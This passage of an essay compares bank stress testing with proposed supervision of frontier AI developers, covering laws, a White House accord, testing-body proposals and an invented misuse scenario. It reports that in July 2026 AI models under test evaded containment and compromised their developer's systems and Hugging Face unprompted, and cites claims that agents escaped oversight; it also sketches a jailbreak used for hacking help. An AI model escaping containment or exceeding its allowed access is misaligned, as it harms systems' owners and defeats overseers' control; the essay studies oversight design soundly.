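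The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself, but only when a developer's information is insufficient or when it is investigating a systemic risk. The Commission can restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, and it can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. On the Act's timetable, these enforcement powers began in August 2026. But the AI Office has no duty to put every developer through the same test or to publish each developer's results. Under the code, developers publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where necessary to deal with the risks.

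In the United States, the main rules come from the states. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to TensorFeed, it covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and, before deploying a new model, a transparency report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks. They must also report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. The law lets developers set their own risk thresholds and does not require an outside test.

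New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It imposes similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises New York's banks and insurers, to assess large developers and publish annual reports. Whether the office will test anything or mainly read what developers send it will depend as much on its staff and budget as on the statute.

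Publishing a framework is a modest requirement. METR (2025) wrote a sample framework that draws on the EU code and SB 53, and warned that it did not believe the sample was state of the art or reduced risks to acceptable levels. METR also did not guarantee that the sample met every legal requirement. But if a similar framework can satisfy the law, having one is little evidence that a developer's models are safe.

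### What the White House accord adds

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI (which the White House now lists as SpaceX) signed a "morally binding" accord. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, with controls to prevent the models from hacking into systems. An internal team will check that the controls work, and so will an independent external auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the board will receive reports from all of them.

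The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim to" hold the first board committee meetings by the same date. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the commitments remain voluntary, and no deadline exists for finishing an audit.

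The auditor's task is to check whether a company's controls "are operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended, so a developer that carefully follows weak standards could pass. The audit resembles the qualitative review of capital planning that Barr counts among the elements of the 2009 test, but the Federal Reserve carried out that review itself. An AI developer hires and presumably pays its auditor, as the issuers of mortgage securities paid the rating agencies. None of the dated commitments requires a company to publish its auditor's findings.

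*White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that, at the launch, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms for the companies as "police yourselves". The accord may still be useful, because auditors who have worked inside six large companies would know far more about how to examine one than anyone does now, and the signed text leaves room for Congress to turn the commitments into law.

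### The tests that broke into real systems

The strongest recent evidence about self-run testing comes from cybersecurity evaluations that went wrong in the summer of 2026. Such evaluations measure how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Developers often run them with some safeguards off to learn what the model could do at its most dangerous, and they try to keep the model in an isolated environment.

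In July, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to contain them during a test and compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. They also compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, though nobody had instructed them to target it. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test. It concluded from its own investigation that the whole industry needs stronger safety and cybersecurity standards.

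OpenAI's case may not be the only one. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee writes that AI agents have broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and other organisations told Senate leaders in a September letter that AI models had escaped human oversight and committed cybersecurity crimes. The letter names no developer, so the incidents it describes may include the one at OpenAI.

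OpenAI disclosed in its own account that the agents got past existing controls. But outsiders can't easily check a company's account of its own failure, and they can't tell whether other incidents went unreported. The letter to the Senate says that AI companies have not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models.

The AI Security Institute wrote in October that rapid progress in AI had outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk and oversee frontier systems, especially as risks now emerge during development. It called for new technical practices and controls.

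These incidents support outside scrutiny of how developers test, but they do not prove that a government would run the tests more safely. They also show that testing a model's hacking ability can result in actual hacking. Bank supervisors never had to manage this kind of risk, because projecting a bank's losses in a severe recession does not cause any loans to default. A public tester of AI models would have to manage it, and so would need secure facilities and some outside check on its own work.

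### Proposals for stronger testing

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then Google DeepMind's chief executive and now its chair, proposed a US-led body to test frontier models for national security threats before release. It would cover open and closed models from any country and check whether users could get around their safeguards. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees the brokerage firms that fund it and is itself supervised by a government regulator. By September, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body that would test models before deployment, according to CNN reporting cited in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Musk suggested instead that rival companies, including Chinese ones, test each other's models.

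A common testing body would produce comparable results, which the developers' present assessments do not. Its charter would determine whether it could act on a bad result. FINRA can fine brokers and expel them from the industry, and a body with FINRA's structure but without those powers could do little more than run tests. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers alone cannot change companies' behaviour. She wants measurement standards, channels for reporting failed checks, and a duty to fix the problems testers find.

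Other proposals would put outsiders inside the companies. OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that would require developers to embed outside evaluators in their work. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) would go further by stationing federal examiners at the companies, an arrangement explicitly modeled on federal oversight of large financial institutions and nuclear power plants. The document names no author, so its political weight is hard to judge.

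Under the framework, federal science, defence, intelligence and health agencies would have six months to write a common scale of hazard levels covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Each level would have required safeguards, much as US laboratories need stricter protections to handle more dangerous germs. Examiners with full access to facilities and models would test whether the safeguards matched each model's risk. Companies could face civil liability and penalties if they knowingly concealed serious risks, or recklessly ignored warning signs, in AI for high-risk military and intelligence work.

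Under a hazard scale, developers would no longer set the thresholds, but supervisors wouldn't have to test any scenario. A supervisor could place a model at the second-highest level without asking what would happen if someone stole it or if several safeguards failed at once.

The most detailed proposal, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Frontier Scenario*, follows an invented company, Unicorn AI, through a year under the group's August 2026 blueprint. A team of 10 to 12 federal examiners works at the company permanently, as Federal Reserve supervisors do at the largest banks. Unicorn notifies the government 45 days before it starts using a new model internally. Specialists from a national laboratory then have 30 days to test a version of the model without its usual safeguards, using tests the company has never seen.

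In the story, Unicorn's own tests place its model just below a threshold. The government's testers then get further on hacking tasks than Unicorn's team did, and their results place the model above it. Unicorn has seven days to submit a plan and cannot use the model internally while it fixes the problem. The disagreement resembles the one between supervisors and banks in 2009, but it is fictional, so it isn't evidence of how often real developers underestimate their models.

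The table compares the accord and three of the proposals with the 2009 test.

| | Who writes the test | Who produces the result | Results by named firm | If a firm does badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAP, 2009 | Supervisors | Supervisors, after reviewing firms' estimates | Published | Six months to raise capital |
| White House accord | Developer | Developer, with checks by an auditor it hires | No dated commitment to publish | Report to a board committee |
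| Hassabis's testing body | The new body | The new body | Depends on its charter | Depends on its charter |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Agencies set hazard levels and safeguards | Resident federal examiners | No provision | Liability for concealment or recklessness, mainly in defence work |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Government specialists, using the developer's thresholds | Government specialists | Confidential, with industry totals for some data | No internal use until the developer fixes the problem |

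The two proposals for resident examiners borrow more from ordinary bank examination than from stress tests. In the Unicorn story, the public can read the company's safety framework but never learns that the government and the company disagreed about a dangerous model. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants to shield companies' regular filings from competitors. That is reasonable for details of how they conduct research, but competition is a weaker reason to conceal that a model crossed a threshold. The group itself asked for "transparent" evaluations in its letter to the Senate.

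### Who supports them and who objects

The companies now ask for regulation themselves. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, embedded evaluators and government authority to block training or releases. He also suggested a pause of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a new model to build the next one. On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for shared limits on AI capabilities, under which developers would prove their safeguards before each further step. In June, OpenAI had already published a blueprint for federal law, which *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines provision by provision.

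David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford but start-ups cannot. Bank supervisors dealt with a similar cost problem by testing only the largest firms, and SB 53 also exempts smaller developers from its heaviest duties. A size limit resolves much of the cost objection, but it leaves out small models that people can download and modify, which also worry safety advocates.

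Congress has not settled the matter. Stan (2026) wrote in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. In October Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, set out six principles in the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). Stiffler (2026) reported in *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI* that they include mandatory safety standards and continuous independent testing. Much of the dispute is about state law. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal framework must replace the states' rules, while Americans for Responsible Innovation wants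 a federal minimum that states can exceed.

In Britain, a parliamentary committee has identified the missing powers, but the government's commitments are less specific. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has called for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI, and Hassabis has endorsed the idea. The AI Security Institute reports that on 22 September Burnham promised to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely and with appropriate transparency. Such standards need not include compulsory tests, and for now the institute tests only with developers' consent.

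Gadinis raises the problem of political pressure, which better test design cannot fix. Since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026, he writes, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve, which led the 2009 test, has answered to the White House. An AI supervisor in an ordinary department would too. Its head could lose the job for publishing a bad result about a company the president favoured, or for resisting pressure to find fault with one the president disliked.

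Gadinis would therefore have an independent board write standards, as in accounting, and have auditors verify that each developer meets them. The accord's auditors would then have something firmer to check than a company's own intentions. But accounting standards mostly govern how a company reports its present position and past results. Banks had audited accounts before 2009, and investors still could not tell which banks would survive a deeper recession.

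## Writing the scenario

A supervisor that wants to know which banks would survive a deeper recession has to decide how deep the recession would be and what kind. In 2009 regulators settled this in a few weeks. The Federal Reserve now follows written rules, set out in its *Policy Statement on the Scenario Design Framework for Stress Testing*. On 30 September, Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the Fed's board had approved a package of reforms, including these rules, by six votes to one.

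### How the Federal Reserve builds a recession

The severely adverse scenario is a table of 28 economic variables, with a value for each of 13 quarters. Sixteen variables describe the United States, including unemployment, growth, house prices, share prices and six interest rates. The other twelve are growth, inflation and the exchange rate for each of the euro area, Britain, Japan and developing Asia. The test projects each bank's capital over the first nine quarters. The table covers four more because a bank's reserves at the end of the ninth quarter depend on the losses the bank expects after that.

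The Federal Reserve sets the path of unemployment first, and the severity of the whole scenario depends on it. The rate normally rises by 3 to 5 percentage points, but if that would leave it below 10 percent, the Federal Reserve usually raises it to at least 10 percent. Unemployment that starts at 8 percent would therefore peak at 11 to 13 percent, while a starting rate of 4 percent would have to rise by 6 points to reach 10 percent.

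The lower unemployment is when the test begins, the bigger the shock, because the peak has stayed at 10 percent. In the Federal Reserve's *2024 Stress Test Scenarios* (2024), unemployment rises by 6.3 points. As actual unemployment crept up, the rise shrank to 5.9 points in the 2025 scenario and 5.5 points in the 2026 one.

The rules for other prices are similar. House prices must fall enough to cut their ratio to disposable income per person by at least 25 percent, or to bring it down to its 2012 low. The more expensive houses are relative to incomes, the further prices may have to fall. Share prices fall by 50 percent plus half of their rise over the previous year, up to 60 percent in total. If shares have fallen over the year, the scenario's drop is smaller.

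The Federal Reserve designs the test this way to avoid making booms and recessions worse. A test that got harsher during a recession would push banks to cut lending just when borrowers most needed it. In good years banks can build capital cheaply, and they may also be making loans that will later go bad. Greg Feldberg, a former Federal Reserve analyst who covered several of the banks in the 2009 test, adds a political reason in written testimony to Congress in June 2024. After several calm years, the people who remember the last crisis have moved on and banks press for easier rules, and a written floor is harder to relax quietly than an official's judgement.

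The Federal Reserve also considered choosing a scenario by its probability, for instance one so bad that the economy would do worse only 1 percent of the time. It decided against this because such estimates depend heavily on the model that produces them, and because a recession is easier to explain. It uses past recessions as a guide instead. Its table lists ten since 1957 and classes five as severe. In the recession of 2007 to 2009, unemployment rose by 5.1 points and output fell by 3.8 percent. In the two-quarter recession of 2020, unemployment rose by 9.4 points and output fell by 9.2 percent. A rise of 5.5 points is therefore slightly larger than the one in 2007 to 2009 and much smaller than the one in 2020.

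The Federal Reserve may add what it calls salient risks to a scenario, because past recessions don't include every risk that matters. If one kind of asset looked badly overpriced, the scenario could include a crash in its price, even if no earlier recession had one. Without some freedom to add new risks, a scenario becomes outdated, which was part of the problem with the tests that the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac kept passing until they failed in 2008.

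### The 2026 scenario and the market shock

In the Federal Reserve's *2026 Stress Test Scenarios*, investors suddenly start avoiding risk. Share prices fall by 58 percent in three quarters, which is the basic 50 percent plus half of the previous year's 16 percent gain. Companies cut jobs and investment, and unemployment rises from 4.5 percent to 10 percent by the third quarter of 2027. The euro area, Britain and Japan also fall into recession. The Federal Reserve (2026) compared the main US figures with the previous year's.

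| | 2025 scenario | 2026 scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | up 5.9 points to 10% | up 5.5 points to 10% |
| Real GDP, peak to trough | −7.8% | −4.6% |
| House prices | −33% | −30% |
| Commercial property prices | −30% | −39% |
| Three-month Treasury rate | down 4.3 points to 0.1% | down 3.6 points to 0.1% |
| Ten-year Treasury yield | down 3.3 points to 1.0% | down 1.8 points to 2.3% |

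The two scenarios are equally severe when measured by peak unemployment, but GDP falls much less in the second. The Federal Reserve attributes this partly to different starting conditions and partly to a new model, which it has published, that calculates GDP from unemployment. Previously, it used judgement to adjust the results of a similar model. A supervisor can evidently make a test milder or harsher without changing peak unemployment, the test's best-known number.

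Eight of the 32 banks in the 2026 test have large trading operations and also face a global market shock, which is a long list of sudden changes in the prices of shares, bonds, currencies and commodities. The test applies these changes to the banks' positions all at once, though they might take three months in reality, and counts the losses in the first quarter. These eight banks and two others must also assume that their largest trading counterparty defaults.

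The Federal Reserve considered writing a separate market shock for each trading bank, aimed at that bank's weak points. This would have revealed more about each bank, but nobody could have compared the results, so the Federal Reserve kept a common shock. However, a single shock can leave some banks better off, because a bank that has bet against a currency gains when the currency falls. The revised rules therefore provide for two market shocks, and each bank's result will use whichever causes it the larger loss.

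### Irish banks and Dexia

Europe's 2010 bank stress test was a notorious failure of scenario design. In July the Committee of European Banking Supervisors published results for 91 banks. Seven failed, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland passed, with Tier 1 ratios under stress of 6.5 and 7.1 percent against a required 6 percent. Four months later Ireland accepted an €85 billion rescue programme, including up to €35 billion for the banks.

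The scenario included a fall in the price of European government bonds, but banks had to apply it only to the bonds they held for trading. They held most of their government bonds with no plan to sell, and those would lose money only if a government defaulted, which the test assumed would not happen.

In Ireland, the test's bigger failure was that it greatly underestimated what the banks would lose on loans to developers and homebuyers. It also left out the possibility that depositors would withdraw their money, as they did that autumn. In March 2011 the Irish central bank published a new test with a harsher scenario and loan losses that an outside firm, BlackRock, had helped to estimate. Under the new test, four banks needed €24 billion of capital between them, including €13.3 billion for Allied Irish Banks.

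By then a new body, the European Banking Authority, was preparing the 2011 test, which was supposed to restore trust. Eight of 90 banks failed, with a combined capital shortfall of €2.5 billion. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian lender, passed with a core Tier 1 ratio of 10.4 percent, more than double the required 5 percent. Less than three months later, Belgium bought Dexia's Belgian bank for €4 billion and joined France and Luxembourg in promising to guarantee up to €90 billion of the group's borrowing.

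Dexia had financed long-term loans and bonds with short-term borrowing, which its lenders stopped renewing. The 2011 stress test scenario made borrowing more expensive for banks but never unavailable. Banks had to make some provision for losses on the government bonds they were holding to maturity, but the scenario included no default. Six days after the results came out, euro area leaders agreed that private holders of Greek bonds should take losses. In December the European Banking Authority valued government bonds at market prices, raised the required capital ratio to 9 percent and found a shortfall of €115 billion. The higher ratio accounts for part of the increase over the stress test's shortfall, so the omitted bond losses don't explain all of it.

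European officials knew that a government might default, since investors were discussing it constantly. But they could hardly publish a scenario in which Greece defaulted while their governments insisted that it would not. Having a public authority write the scenario stops banks from choosing a recession they can survive, but it also lets governments leave out events that would embarrass them. An AI supervisor might be equally reluctant to write a scenario in which the defence ministry's AI system fails.

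### Silicon Valley Bank

Regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank on 10 March 2023. According to the Federal Reserve's review of the failure, the bank was already large enough to face heightened standards but had never been through the supervisory stress test. The rules that apply to a large bank depend on its average assets over four quarters, and this bank's average passed $100 billion only in 2021. Under the looser timetable that regulators adopted in 2019 for banks of its size, its first test was due in 2024.

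An earlier test might well have missed the problem. Silicon Valley Bank had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. The severely adverse scenarios of the time were all recessions in which interest rates fell or stayed close to zero. But the Federal Reserve raised its main rate from near zero in March 2022 to more than 4.5 percent by February 2023. By the end of 2022, the bonds that the bank intended to hold to maturity were worth about $15 billion less than its accounts showed, and its total equity was about $16 billion. When it announced a loss on other bonds in March 2023, depositors withdrew $42 billion in a day, roughly a quarter of their deposits.

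A more severe recession of the usual kind would not have exposed this, because a further drop in interest rates would have made the bonds more valuable. This is a serious problem for the Federal Reserve's argument for relying on one scenario. The Federal Reserve accepts that no single scenario can cover everything, but reasons that if the scenario is harsh enough, banks will also be able to withstand other events that cause losses of a similar size. That reasoning works for banks that lose money in recessions, but much less well for a bank whose main risk is a rise in interest rates.

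Feldberg thinks a scenario with rising rates would have been useful but might not have been enough to catch the problem. He cites an analysis by Francisco Covas of the Bank Policy Institute, a banking lobby group, which found that higher rates would also have raised the bank's projected interest income, offsetting some of the fall in the value of its bonds. Feldberg notes that Covas may have been arguing in the interest of the institute's members, but agrees with the point. Capital rules also let banks of this size exclude most unrealised bond losses from their capital ratios, so a test built on those ratios would have excluded those losses too.

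Feldberg prefers a separate measure, which the Basel Committee of international bank supervisors agreed on in 2004 and the United States never adopted. It estimates how much of the present value of a bank's equity would disappear if interest rates suddenly changed. In its filings, Silicon Valley Bank estimated the loss from a 2-point rise at 22 percent in 2020 and 35 percent in 2021. The Basel threshold for singling out a bank is a loss of more than 15 percent of its Tier 1 capital. The two percentages have slightly different bases, but the bank was so far over the threshold that the difference hardly matters. The bank published this warning, which required no stress test, more than a year before it failed.

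### Several scenarios, and tests that start from failure

The obvious remedy is to use more than one scenario. Feldberg and his colleagues at the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research suggested this a decade before his 2024 testimony. By 2024, the Bank of England and the European Central Bank were running exploratory scenarios every other year. These examine a risk that the main test leaves out, and usually have no automatic effect on a bank's capital requirement.

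The Federal Reserve also added two exploratory scenarios to its 2025 test, which Banking Dive noted would not affect capital requirements. Supervisors can be more imaginative with such scenarios because banks have less reason to fight them. But a bank that does badly in one can carry on as before unless supervisors find another way to press it. If every scenario counted and the worst result set the requirement, each additional scenario could raise the capital that banks must hold but never lower it. In its revised rules, the Federal Reserve says that it does not generally expect to issue more scenarios.

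The two market shocks are a partial exception, since the larger loss does count, but they would not have helped with Silicon Valley Bank. The market shock that the Federal Reserve proposed for 2026 assumed that investors expected persistently high inflation, but it applies only to the big trading banks. In the recession scenario that all 32 banks face, inflation and interest rates fall. A bank with little trading and large holdings of long-term bonds would again have faced a scenario that favored it.

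A reverse stress test starts from the firm's failure and works back to the events that could cause it. The bank in the earlier example had capital of 8 and a minimum of 4.5, so any loss above 3.5 would put it in breach. An ordinary test estimates whether a specified recession would cause a loss that large, while a reverse test is used to identify events that could, such as a property crash, a fraud or a jump in interest rates. British regulators have required banks to run reverse stress tests since 2010.

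Silicon Valley Bank could have done this calculation at the end of 2021 without predicting what the Federal Reserve was about to do. If a 2-point rise in interest rates would remove 35 percent of the value of its equity, and losses grew in proportion to the rise, then a rise of just under 6 points would remove all of it. A manager who saw that figure would then have to ask what smaller rise would be enough to frighten depositors.

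In a reverse test, each firm identifies what could make it fail, so a supervisor cannot publish comparable results. A firm that wants to avoid scrutiny can also name something extremely unlikely. Reverse tests are most useful to the people who write next year's common scenario. If ten banks independently named a jump in interest rates, supervisors would have a good reason to include one.

### Testing a developer as well as its models

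Most AI tests in use today are tests of individual models. Bank supervisors likewise study the risks of particular loans, but only as a step towards assessing the whole bank, because a loan that is harmless to a bank with plenty of capital can bankrupt one with very little.

The same is true of AI models. Two companies could have equally capable models, but one could have weights that are very hard to steal and staff who notice abuse within an hour, while the other has neither. Testing the models would give both companies the same result, whereas testing the developers would put their security, safeguards and incident response under stress. In the OpenAI incident of July 2026, the failure was in the company's containment.

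In a close precedent from banking, the European Central Bank told 109 banks in 2024 to assume that a cyberattack had got past all their defences and damaged the databases of their core systems. It then examined how they would respond and recover, and 28 of them had to carry out an actual recovery test and provide evidence that it had worked. Because the banks had to assume the attack had succeeded, they could not answer by describing how good their defences were.

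But a well-run company could still own a model that no safeguard can control, and an excellent incident team would then be of little help. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve researchers writing in a personal capacity, make a mathematical version of this argument in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They study AI agents, which are models that take actions as well as produce text, and prove that no amount of detection can substitute for prevention when harm is irreversible. The proof assumes that review cannot stop the harmful action in time, and that assumption already contains most of the conclusion. Still, the proof helps show that tests of a developer's response are useful for harm that keeps growing until somebody stops it. For a single catastrophic act, the supervisor has to test the model and its safeguards before anyone uses it.

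### Setting severity without past recessions

An AI supervisor would have no equivalent of the table of ten recessions. Banks calculate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the probability that the borrower defaults, the share of the money the bank would lose, and the amount outstanding. Nagaraj and Lee adapt this formula to AI agents by multiplying the probability of a harmful action, its severity, and its "blast radius", or how far the harm spreads. A scenario assumes that the harmful event has happened, so no probability is needed, but someone still has to put numbers on severity and spread. Nagaraj and Lee use only illustrative numbers and call finding real ones the central open problem.

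A supervisor can start from recorded incidents, but few are public and they date quickly. An attack that needed an expert team two years ago may now need one person with a good model. A scenario based on last year's incidents would therefore prepare developers for less capable attackers than they now face.

Nuclear regulators have faced a similar gap. The United States has never had a terrorist assault on a nuclear power plant, so its regulator specifies the attackers a plant must be able to repel, including their numbers, weapons and training. An AI supervisor could likewise describe an attacker by skill, budget and time, and give that attacker the best AI tools on the market. As those tools improved, the scenario would get harder without anyone rewriting it. Choosing the attacker would still require judgement, and developers would dispute the choice, but they could see what the supervisor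 had assumed.

The 10 percent floor is also worth copying. A year without serious incidents might mean that safeguards are working, or that attackers have been lucky or unnoticed. If the scenario's severity followed recent experience, a quiet year would lead to an easy test just when a developer was most tempted to cut its safety staff. A fixed minimum severity would prevent this.

There is also a case for aiming the scenario at widely used models. Nagaraj and Lee point out that when many agents rely on the same model, one fault can affect all of them at once, and adding more agents does not spread the risk. A national fall in house prices is a similar risk for banks because it affects every mortgage at the same time.

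### Fitting a yearly test to frequent releases

The Federal Reserve based its proposed 2026 scenario on data up to 29 August 2025, invited public comment, updated the figures in January and published results in June. The ten months between the data cutoff and the results are tolerable for banks because their loans mostly last for years. In that time, a frontier AI developer may release several models and use others only internally.

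The developer's security, monitoring and chain of command probably change more slowly than its models, so an annual test of the company could still make sense. Models would need tests triggered by events, such as a public release or the start of internal use. Americans for Responsible Innovation's proposal works this way, requiring 45 days' notice before a company uses a new model internally. The weak point is the definition of a new model, because a developer in a hurry would have an incentive to call a large improvement a minor update. The trigger would therefore have to depend on measured capability rather than the name.

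The market shock applies to the positions a bank held on one particular day, which was 17 October 2025 for the 2026 test. The Federal Reserve tells banks the date within two weeks after it has passed, so they can't adjust their positions in advance to improve their results. An AI supervisor could also pick a past date and test the developer on every model it was running that day, including internal models that only its own researchers used.

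### A scenario for three developers

Suppose a supervisor writes a scenario for three invented developers, A, B and C, about the misuse of each one's most widely used model.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | 300 million | 40 million | 5 million |
| How they reach the model | A's own app and servers | Mostly through two cloud companies | Through 600 business customers that run copies on their own servers |
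| What the developer can see | All use, at once | Cloud companies' records, 12 hours late | Only what customers report |
| How it can block misuse | Directly | Directly on its own servers, otherwise through the cloud companies | With an update that each customer must install |

At 2 a.m. on a Saturday, a criminal group starts using a newly found way around the model's safeguards to get help breaking into computer systems, which the model is supposed to refuse. The method works almost every time. The group begins with 100 accounts, and as word spreads, the number of accounts using the method doubles every 12 hours. For the first 24 hours, nobody outside the company reports anything.

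The developer has 24 hours from the start to detect the misuse and 48 hours from the start to contain it. The misuse is detected when someone with the authority to act knows about it, and contained when fewer than one in 100 further attempts succeed on any copy of the model. By the detection deadline 400 accounts are using the method, and by the containment deadline 1,600 are. A developer that took 72 hours to contain the misuse would have a shortfall of 24 hours, during which the number of accounts would have quadrupled to 6,400.

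All three developers face the same 100 accounts, for the same reason that all banks face the same recession, but the scenario affects them differently. At A, the criminals start with one in every 3 million accounts, which makes them hard to spot, but A can block them everywhere as soon as it finds them. At C, they start with one in every 50,000, but C may not hear of them until a customer calls, and it then has to persuade 600 companies to install an update over a weekend.

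A developer may contain the model by switching it off altogether. The supervisor records how many legitimate users would lose the service, because a company that would have to cut off hospitals might hesitate in a real emergency. Similarly, banks in the 2009 test could not improve their ratios by shrinking.

The supervisor could run this test without anyone carrying out a real attack. It could name several harmless topics, have the developers set their safeguards to refuse them for a few months, and then use its own accounts to get around one of the refusals.

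The figures in this scenario are invented, and a real supervisor's first figures would be based on little more evidence. After a year or two the supervisor would know how long developers take, but if it set the limits at what most of them could manage, the industry would in effect be writing its own standard. It would do better to base the limits on the harm, by estimating how many criminals with this kind of help the likely victims could cope with.

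The supervisor also gives each developer a reverse test, in which the developer identifies what could keep the misuse going for a month. Developer A might answer that the criminals could imitate ordinary security work so well that its monitors never flagged them. Developer B might name a dispute with a cloud company over who is responsible. For Developer C, one customer that never installs the update would be enough.

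## Whether the supervisor or the firm produces the estimate

A scenario specifies unemployment rates and house prices, and either the supervisor or the bank has to estimate how much the bank would lose in it. In 2009 the banks made the first estimates, and supervisors changed them where they disagreed. Since then European supervisors have left most of the modelling to the banks, while the Federal Reserve has built its own models. The choice matters because a bank that projects smaller losses may be able to hold less capital.

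### Three ways to divide the work

In the European tests, each bank estimates its own losses and supervisors challenge the estimates. The European Banking Authority publishes the scenario and a common method, and each bank uses its own models to project three years of losses, assuming that its balance sheet does not change. Supervisors compare the projections with those of a "challenger" model and question the bank about the differences. *Modeling Your Stress Away* (Niepmann and Stebunovs, 2018) notes that the published figures may include changes that supervisors obtained in these discussions. But supervisors start from the bank's number and have to find a reason to reject it.

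European supervisors have been taking over more of the calculation. PwC's *EBA publishes draft stress test methodology and templates for 2025* describes draft rules that moved most forecasts of interest rates and margins from the banks to a platform run by the European Central Bank. The software company FIS reports in *Supervisory stress testing expectations and impacts on European banks* that the central bank's staff also visited banks during the 2025 test to check their work.

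The Federal Reserve makes its own estimates of banks' losses. Banks must file detailed data, down to individual loans for some portfolios, and the Federal Reserve runs the data through models that treat every bank alike, so two banks with identical loans get identical projected losses. If a bank's data are too poor to use, the Federal Reserve assigns a high loss rate, which gives the bank a reason to file good data. In June the Federal Reserve (2026) projected that 32 banks would lose $708 billion in its scenario, including $625 billion on loans.

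Supervisors and firms can also each produce an estimate. US law requires the largest banks to test themselves on the Federal Reserve's scenario and publish a summary, though only the Federal Reserve's estimate sets their capital requirement. The Systemic Risk Centre favors running both because banks know their own business better, while supervisors can compare firms and draw on data from all of them. The centre also expects the most plausible outcome to lie between the two estimates. That is true only if banks and supervisors err in opposite directions, but before 2008 both underestimated mortgage losses.

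### One credit card portfolio, step by step

The calculation finds the expected loss by multiplying the probability of default by the amount owed and the share lost. In an invented example, a bank has 2 million credit card accounts with an average balance of $5,000, or $10 billion in total.

The supervisor first estimates how many customers will default. Past data suggest that 9.5 percent would do so over nine quarters in normal times, and that each extra point of unemployment adds one percentage point to that share. Unemployment rises by 5.5 points in the 2026 scenario, so 15 percent of customers default.

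| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Accounts that default (15% of 2 million) | 300,000 |
| Average balance at default | $6,500 |
| Exposure at default | $1.95 billion |
| Share lost | 90% |
| Loss | $1.76 billion |
| Loss as a share of the original $10 billion | 17.6% |

The balance at default is higher than the $5,000 average because borrowers in trouble tend to use more of their credit limit before they stop paying. The bank recovers little because the debt has no collateral. The result is close to the 17.1 percent that the Federal Reserve projected for credit cards in 2026.

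Suppose the bank estimates from its own records that each extra point of unemployment adds only half a point to the default rate. Then 12.25 percent of customers default and the loss is $1.43 billion. If the bank also ignored the extra borrowing before default, the loss would be $1.10 billion, more than a third below the supervisor's estimate. The bank's assumption about unemployment might be correct, because its customers may be more careful than its rivals' customers.

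### When banks' own models set their capital

Basel II, a 2004 international agreement, let large banks use their own models to set risk weights if their supervisors approved the models. A bank that estimated a lower probability of default could hold less capital against the same loan. European banks began using these rules in 2007, so most of the evidence comes from the financial crisis and the years after it.

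Niepmann and Stebunovs review several studies of these models. Behn and colleagues found that German banks' models predicted fewer defaults than occurred. Loans made under the model-based rules had higher default and loss rates than other loans, yet carried lower risk weights. Mariathasan and Merrouche found that risk weights fell after regulators approved a bank's model, and fell more at banks with little capital. Plosser and Santos also found, in US data on large shared corporate loans, that banks with little capital gave lower estimates of risk. This pattern is hard to explain as honest error, because the banks with the least capital had the most to gain from optimistic estimates.

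In 2013 the Basel Committee compared how 32 big international banks modelled the same borrowers. It calculated that differences in modelling could move a bank's capital ratio by up to 2 percentage points either way from a benchmark of 10 percent, though most banks were within 1 point. The comparison measured how much the banks disagreed, not whether their estimates were biased, but the disagreement makes published ratios much less comparable than they look.

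### How European banks changed their models

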